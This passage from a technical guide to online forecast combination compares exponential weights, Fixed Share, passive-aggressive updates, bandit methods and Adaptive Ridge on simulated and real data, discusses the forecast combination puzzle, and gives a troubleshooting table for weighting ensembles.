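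- Replace every outcome after a certain date with nonsense. No forecast issued up to that date should change. If one does, the code is using information from the future.

The weights often show why results look wrong. On the French data, exponential weights without the gradient trick had errors of 0.784, 0.783 and 0.784 GW at learning rates of 0.02, 0.1 and 2. The rate made almost no difference because all three values were high enough to put nearly all the weight on the leader.

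| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The weights stay close to 1/K | The learning rate is too low, often because the assumed range of losses is too wide | Multiply η by the gap between the members' total losses. If the result is far below 1, try a higher η in validation |
| One member keeps nearly all the weight after it gets worse | Its old lead in total loss is too large | Use Fixed Share or discount old losses |
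| The weights swing from day to day | The learning rate is too high, the window is too short or the members are nearly identical | Try a lower η or a longer window. If the members are nearly identical, the swings hardly affect the forecast |
| Changing a parameter has no effect | η is so high that the leader gets all the weight, the window is longer than the record, or C is larger than any PA-I step | Try values that differ by several factors of ten and compare the weights |
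| Changing UCB1's bonus has no effect | The code scores every member in every round, so all the bonuses are equal | Use a full-information method |
| A member that often abstains has most of the weight | The code records missing losses as zero | Use the specialist update |
| One outcome distorts the weights for months | The outcome is wrong or the loss has no cap | Check the data, then cap the losses or use PA-I |
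| The weights shift before the relevant outcomes are known | The code uses future information | Check when each outcome became available |
| The weights become zero or "not a number" | The exponentials are too small for the computer to represent | Subtract the smallest total loss from every total before taking exponentials |
| Repeated runs on the same data give very different results | The method draws members at random | Report the spread over many runs, and consider Exp3-IX if the system will run only once |

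## How the methods have performed, and when the plain average wins

Methods that keep adjusting their weights have often beaten the plain average by a wide margin on simulated forecasts. The margins are usually smaller on real forecasts, and the methods can rank in a completely different order.

### Fifteen methods on simulated drift

The broadest comparison is in the current version of the paper by Bertsimas and Boussioux. Their target is a sine wave with a period of 500 rounds, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each of ten members forecasts the outcome plus its own error. A member's bias (its average error) is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the standard deviation of its error is between 0 and 0.5. In seven of the eight scenarios, a disturbance changes the errors over 4,000 rounds.

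The last 1,000 rounds were the test period. The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE) in those rounds, averaged over 30 random seeds, for the plain average and five of the other methods. Hedge here means exponential weights computed from all past rounds, and Adaptive Ridge is the researchers' own method.

| Disturbance | Plain average | Hedge | Windowed EWA | Fixed Share | PA-I | Adaptive Ridge |
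|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.124 | 0.133 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| Gradual drift in every member | 0.206 | 0.224 | 0.207 | 0.136 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| Sudden shift during the test | 0.177 | 0.259 | 0.149 | 0.113 | 0.048 | 0.208 |
| Periodic drift | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.126 | 0.097 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| Steadily growing bias | 0.145 | 0.155 | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Growing noise in three members | 0.173 | 0.164 | 0.149 | 0.105 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
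| Growing noise in the best member | 0.143 | 0.202 | 0.167 | 0.107 | 0.053 | 0.045 |
| Gradual drift, highly correlated errors | 0.313 | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.220 | 0.096 | 0.085 |

Hedge lost to the plain average in six of the eight scenarios, including the one without drift. This is consistent with its guarantee, which only ensures a loss close to that of the best single member. Without drift, a typical member has a mean squared error of 1/6, half from bias and half from noise. Both are independent between members, so averaging ten members cuts the error to 1/60, for an RMSE of about 0.13. Only about 5% of members do better than that, and in most runs none of the ten does, so Hedge can lose even if it follows the best member perfectly.

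Fixed Share beat the plain average in all eight scenarios. It did better than Hedge even without drift, probably because it keeps returning weight to every member and so continues to average their errors.

PA-I did much better still because its weights can take any value. The least noisy of ten members has a standard deviation of only about 0.045, but its bias is typically about 0.25 in either direction. Exponential weights computed from the members' own losses penalise it for that bias, but PA-I can give it a large weight and use the other members to cancel the bias.

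The sudden shift comes at round 3,400, when every member's bias changes at once. PA-I had the lowest error of all 15 methods there, because it keeps no running total of past losses. Hedge's weights still depended on more than 3,000 rounds of outdated losses.

### Why the order reversed on real forecasts

The researchers also tested the methods on three real problems:

- hourly wind speed at an industrial site in Morocco, with six members
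- the energy use of household appliances, with ten members
- the strength of tropical cyclones 24 hours ahead in two ocean basins, with seven members

The paper doesn't test Hedge or Fixed Share on these data. In its 2023 version, windowed EWA is called "Exp3". Ridge regression fits one fixed set of weights and penalises large ones.

| RMSE | Wind (m/s) | Energy (Wh) | North Atlantic cyclones (knots) | Eastern Pacific cyclones (knots) |
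|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single member in hindsight | 0.756 | 80.0 | 12.2 | 15.3 |
| Plain average | 0.783 | 79.4 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Windowed EWA | 0.690 | 78.8 | 11.5 | 14.9 |
| Passive-aggressive | 0.868 | 149.1 | 12.4 | 22.9 |
| Ridge | 0.718 | 76.4 | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| Adaptive Ridge | 0.626 | 59.4 | 10.2 | 12.1 |

Passive-aggressive updates did far better than exponential weights in the simulation but came last in three of the four columns. The design of the simulation explains part of this. Each simulated member's forecast is the actual outcome plus an error, so it already contains the random noise in the outcome. A combination that cancels the members' errors can therefore predict that noise, which is how Adaptive Ridge reached an RMSE of 0.033 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Real outcomes contain surprises that no member could foresee, and a passive-aggressive update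 changes the weights in response to each one.

Similar members make this worse. All ten energy members are linear models, so their forecasts are probably much alike. If they all forecast 100 Wh and the outcome is 300 Wh, the basic update with ε = 0 changes the weights so that the ensemble forecasts 300 Wh the next time they all forecast 100 Wh. When outcomes vary independently around a level that every member forecasts correctly, the update doubles the mean squared error and raises the RMSE by 41%. The RMSE on the energy data was 88% above the plain average's, so this kind of overreaction explains at most part of the excess.

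Tuning may account for some of the rest. In the simulation, the researchers tuned both the tolerance ε and the parameter C, which limits the size of each correction. For the real data they list only ε, with values up to 2. Unless they rescaled the energy data first, the tolerance was at most 2 Wh, while the plain average has an RMSE of 79 Wh on that series, so almost every outcome would trigger a correction.

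The experiments don't separate these causes. A fairer test would tune C on the real data as well, and subtract the members' average from every forecast before updating. Until someone runs it, the real results are evidence against passive-aggressive updates with these settings, and the simulated results provide little evidence about how PA-I performs on outcomes that nobody can predict.

### Adaptive Ridge, a method that learns how to react

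Adaptive Ridge had the lowest RMSE on all the real data, 17% to 25% below the plain average. It fits a rule that turns recent errors into weights:

$$w_t=\beta_0+V_0z_t,$$

where $z_t$ lists every member's errors over the last few rounds. The baseline weights $\beta_0$ and the matrix $V_0$ come from one regression on past data and then stay fixed. The weights themselves change every round. If a member's errors follow a daily cycle, for example, the rule can learn to lower its weight just before it usually goes wrong, whereas exponential weights and passive-aggressive updates can only react afterwards.

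Adaptive Ridge minimises the error under the worst small perturbation of the members' forecasts, which is equivalent to penalising large weights. This protects against moderate changes in the forecasts, but it isn't a regret guarantee and doesn't cover error patterns absent from the training data. After the simulated sudden shift, Adaptive Ridge did worse than the plain average and had more than four times the error of PA-I.

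The rule also needs a long record. With ten members and a window of three rounds, it has 310 coefficients. Under gradual drift, with 200 rounds of history, its RMSE was 0.305, compared with 0.206 for the plain average and 0.084 for a ridge regression refitted on recent rounds. Its error roughly matched the refitted regression's at 1,000 rounds and was lower at 2,000, which is five and a half years of daily forecasts.

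Fixed ridge weights beat the plain average in every column of the real data. On the North Atlantic cyclones, adapting the weights reduced the RMSE only from 10.3 to 10.2 knots, so almost all of the gain over the plain average came from the fixed weights.

### Three COVID-19 waves

Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, tested bandit methods on daily US case counts. The ensemble's ten members range from models of how an infection spreads to simple extrapolations. The methods set the weights using a calibration window, and the ensemble then forecasts the next 5 to 30 days. Six of the 12 test configurations use 10-day windows, and the other six use windows of 30 to 80 days.

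To measure uncertainty, the researchers made 300 copies of each window with random noise added, and refitted every member to each copy. "Deterministic" methods average the members' forecasts within each copy. "Stochastic" methods draw one member for each day, using the weights as probabilities. The spread of forecasts across the 300 copies gives the prediction intervals.

The main measure is the weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better. It combines the absolute error of the median forecast with scores for 11 prediction intervals. Each interval's score is its width plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside it, so both overconfident and needlessly wide intervals raise the WIS.

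| Method | Mean WIS | RMSE | Outcomes inside the 95% interval | Lower WIS than the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3, stochastic | 24,439 | 42,718 | 91% | 6 of 12 |
| Exp3, deterministic | 24,773 | 41,817 | 82% | 9 of 12 |
| Weights proportional to 1/WIS | 24,915 | 40,029 | 76% | 6 of 12 |
| Best single member (exponential smoothing) | 25,152 | 37,794 | 53% | 6 of 12 |
| Plain average | 25,381 | 41,220 | 76% | |
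| UCB, deterministic | 26,306 | 42,128 | 71% | 6 of 12 |

Stochastic Exp3 has the lowest mean weighted interval score (WIS), but its mean is only 3.7% below the plain average's, and it won in only half the configurations. Its RMSE is 3.6% higher than the plain average's. Scores were several times lower in the first wave than in the third, so the mean mostly reflects the later waves.

Most of Exp3's advantage seems to come from drawing members rather than learning which are good. Karami and colleagues also ran stochastic ε-greedy, which picks a random member with probability ε and otherwise the one with the lowest total loss. With ε = 1 it ignores the losses, yet its mean WIS of 24,642 achieved more than three-quarters of stochastic Exp3's improvement over the plain average. Drawing one member per copy keeps the members' disagreement in the prediction intervals, while averaging removes much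 of it. Learning helped somewhat, since ε = 0.5 gave a mean WIS of 23,850, but that was the best result among several values of ε on the test data.

The short windows gave the methods little data to learn from. The default ε is √(K/m) for K members and a window of m days, so it equals 1 with ten members and ten days. UCB tries every member once before it compares them, so after ten days it has picked each member once. If the code follows the published algorithm, deterministic UCB is identical to the plain average in half of the configurations, and its worse mean score comes entirely from the longer windows.

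Changing UCB's constant from 0.5 to 10 had no effect on the deterministic version, whose mean WIS stayed at 26,306.1. The losses are squared errors in numbers of cases, so a miss of 1,000 cases gives a loss of a million, while the exploration bonus never exceeds 7 in an 80-day window, even with the constant at 10. The bonus was therefore too small to affect the results, and after the first ten days UCB was equivalent to follow-the-leader.

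Exp3 used only the drawn member's loss in each round, although the losses of all ten members were known. It also used rewards but left out the uniform draws that the reward version needs. In a ten-day window, a member drawn on the first day jumps from a weight of 0.10 to 0.49 if it is the best that day, because daily rescaling gives the best member a reward of 1. Using 300 copies reduces some of this randomness. Exponential weights on all ten losses would have avoided it, but the study didn't include that method.

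The losses also measure how well each model fits the days it was fitted to, not how well it forecasts new ones, so a flexible model can earn a large weight by fitting noise. The researchers scored the models this way because refitting the epidemic models on parts of a ten-day window would have been unstable.

In the ten-day windows, exponential smoothing had the lowest WIS in five of six configurations. In the longer windows, deterministic Exp3 did best in three configurations and a simple trend method in the other three. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer bandit methods to simpler ones when the record is this short, though it doesn't show that they are a poor choice for epidemics.

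### Where learned weights won clearly

Dhanuka and colleagues combined five weather forecasting systems to predict temperature over India up to three days ahead, and tested the combined forecast on data from 2024 and 2025. The scores are CRPS in degrees, averaged over all lead times.

| Forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|
| Best single member | 0.583 |
| Second-best member | 0.615 |
| The other three members | 1.015 to 1.193 |
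| Plain average | 0.699 |
| Exponential weights | 0.537 |
| VT-MOS | 0.515 |
| VT-MOS with a trained combination as an extra member | 0.503 |

The plain average did worse than either of the two good members because it gave 60% of the weight to three much poorer ones. A reweighting method can easily learn differences in skill this large.

VT-MOS, the researchers' own method, measures its regret against the best fixed combination. It draws 1,000 random sets of weights, treats each set as a member, applies exponential weights to these members and merges their forecasts with a version of Vovk's formula. Its regret grows only like ln T, but the constants are large. For five members, a temperature range of 40 °C and 730 days, the leading term of the bound is about 527 °C, or 0.72 °C per day, which is more than the plain average's entire loss.

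The result for ordinary exponential weights is less certain. In separate city-level results, they lost to the plain average in each of ten Indian cities (by 1.055 to 0.885 in Delhi, for example), and the paper doesn't explain why this conflicts with the national figures. VT-MOS beat the plain average in both the city and national results.

Ballarin and colleagues built eight ensembles of 1,000 neural networks each to forecast quarterly US GDP growth. The networks are echo state networks, whose internal connections are random and fixed, so only the output layer needs fitting. The members of four ensembles differ only in their random connections, while those of the other four also differ in how long they retain past information. The table shows mean squared error relative to a forecast that always predicts the historical mean.

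| Combination method | Range over the eight ensembles | Ensembles in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.73 to 0.92 | 0 |
| Exponential weights, fixed rate | 0.64 to 0.87 | 0 |
| AdaHedge | 0.51 to 0.76 | 2 |
| Follow-the-leader | 0.48 to 0.74 | 6 |

All three learning methods beat the plain average in all eight ensembles. Averaging helped little because the networks tend to make the same mistakes. In one ensemble, the median network scored 0.940 and the average of all 1,000 scored 0.921, where lower is better. If their errors had been independent, averaging would have removed nearly all of them. A simple regression on the previous quarter's growth, which scored 0.758, also beat the plain average in seven of the eight ensembles.

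Follow-the-leader has the worst guarantee of the three learning methods, but it did best here because some networks stayed well ahead of the rest. The fixed-rate version's learning rate was so low that it stayed close to the plain average in the first four ensembles. But ten years of quarterly data yield only 40 outcomes, so a few unusual quarters could change the ranking.

Zhang and colleagues earlier reported that their system, OneNet, reduced average mean squared error on four datasets by 53% compared with the previous leading method. OneNet adds short-term weights from a small neural network to ordinary exponential weights. Because it includes two forecasting networks that keep retraining, the 53% doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The figure also depends heavily on the electricity-use dataset, where the error of 48-step forecasts fell by 69%, compared with 10% to 28% on the other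 three. The electricity errors are so much larger that they account for about 95% of the total reduction.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Estimated weights often lose to the plain average in practice, even though the best set of weights can't in theory be worse than equal weights, which are one of the possible choices. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004.

Much of the answer is that estimating the weights adds an error of its own. Suppose two members have no bias, and their errors have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. If the first has weight w, the mean squared error of the combination is

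$$V(w)=V^*+(w-w^*)^2D,$$

where w* is the best weight, V* is the error at that weight and D is the variance of the difference between the two members' errors. Equal weights therefore lose $(\tfrac12-w^*)^2D$ compared with the best weights. A regression on n past rounds estimates w* with a variance of about $V^*/(nD)$, so estimated weights lose about V*/n on average.

For example, suppose two members' errors have standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best weight on the first member is 0.73, far from one-half, but it gives a mean squared error of 0.968, only 2.5% below the 0.993 from equal weights. The regression needs about 40 rounds to estimate the weight well enough to beat equal weights.

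With K members, the regression has K − 1 weights to estimate, which adds about (K − 1)V*/n to the expected mean squared error, where V* is the lowest possible error and n is the number of rounds. If the error of equal weights is higher than V* by a fraction g, the regression needs roughly n = (K − 1)/g rounds to match equal weights.

| Members | Equal weights 2% worse than the best | 5% worse | 10% worse |
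|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 rounds | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 450 rounds | 180 | 90 |
| 30 | 1,450 rounds | 580 | 290 |

These figures assume independent errors and no drift. Drift makes the weights harder to estimate because the forecaster has to forget old rounds. With ten members and a memory of 100 rounds, estimating the weights adds about 9% to the mean squared error however long the ensemble runs, so adapting is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than that.

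This fits much of the evidence. The COVID-19 windows had at most 80 days for ten members, and the plain average was hard to beat. The wind and energy ensembles had more than 4,000 training rounds each, and even fixed regression weights beat the plain average. In the simulated gradual drift, the plain average's mean squared error was more than seven times Adaptive Ridge's, so good weights reduced error by far more than estimating them added.

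Exponential weights change less erratically than regression weights. Without the gradient trick, though, they gradually concentrate on the best single member, which may be worse than the plain average, as it was in the simulation without drift. With the trick, they clearly beat the plain average on the French electricity data.

A forecaster can compromise between estimated and equal weights. In the two-member example, after 40 rounds, estimated weights and equal weights each lose about 2.5% compared with the best weights. A weight halfway between the estimate and one-half loses about half as much, because it halves both the estimation error and the gap between equal weights and the best weights.

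### Entering the plain average as an extra member

A simple safeguard is to add the plain average of the K members to the ensemble as member K + 1. Exponential weights then guarantees a loss not much higher than that of the plain average or the best single member, whichever is lower. For ten members and 1,000 rounds, the regret bound rises only from 33.9 to 34.6, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of members. For squared error between 0 and 1, the bound rises from 4.6 to 4.8.

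Suppose ten members have independent errors, with a mean squared error of 0.10 for the best and 0.11 for each of the others. Their plain average has a mean squared error of about 0.011. With only these ten members, exponential weights slowly moves towards the best one and loses most of the benefit of averaging. If the plain average is added as an eleventh member and η = 1/2, it has about 86 times the weight of the best single member after 100 rounds.

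The protection can still be weak at first. If the plain average has a mean squared error of 0.01, its total loss over 1,000 rounds is 10, so under a bound of 4.8 the ensemble's loss could be up to 48% higher. A forecaster who trusts the plain average can give it half of the starting weight. This lowers the bound on the ensemble's extra loss relative to the plain average to 2 ln 2, or about 1.4, but raises the bound relative to each original member to 2 ln 20, or about 6.0.

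If the plain average is best only in some periods, the forecaster can use Fixed Share on the same K + 1 members. Its guarantee then covers sequences that use the plain average while the ranking is unclear and switch to a single member once that member is clearly better.

A forecaster who can't decide between Fixed Share, PA-I and the plain average can run all three as members of a new ensemble and combine their forecasts by exponential weights, after clipping PA-I's forecasts to the known range. For squared error between 0 and 1, the total loss is at most 2 ln 3, or about 2.2, above that of the best of the three.
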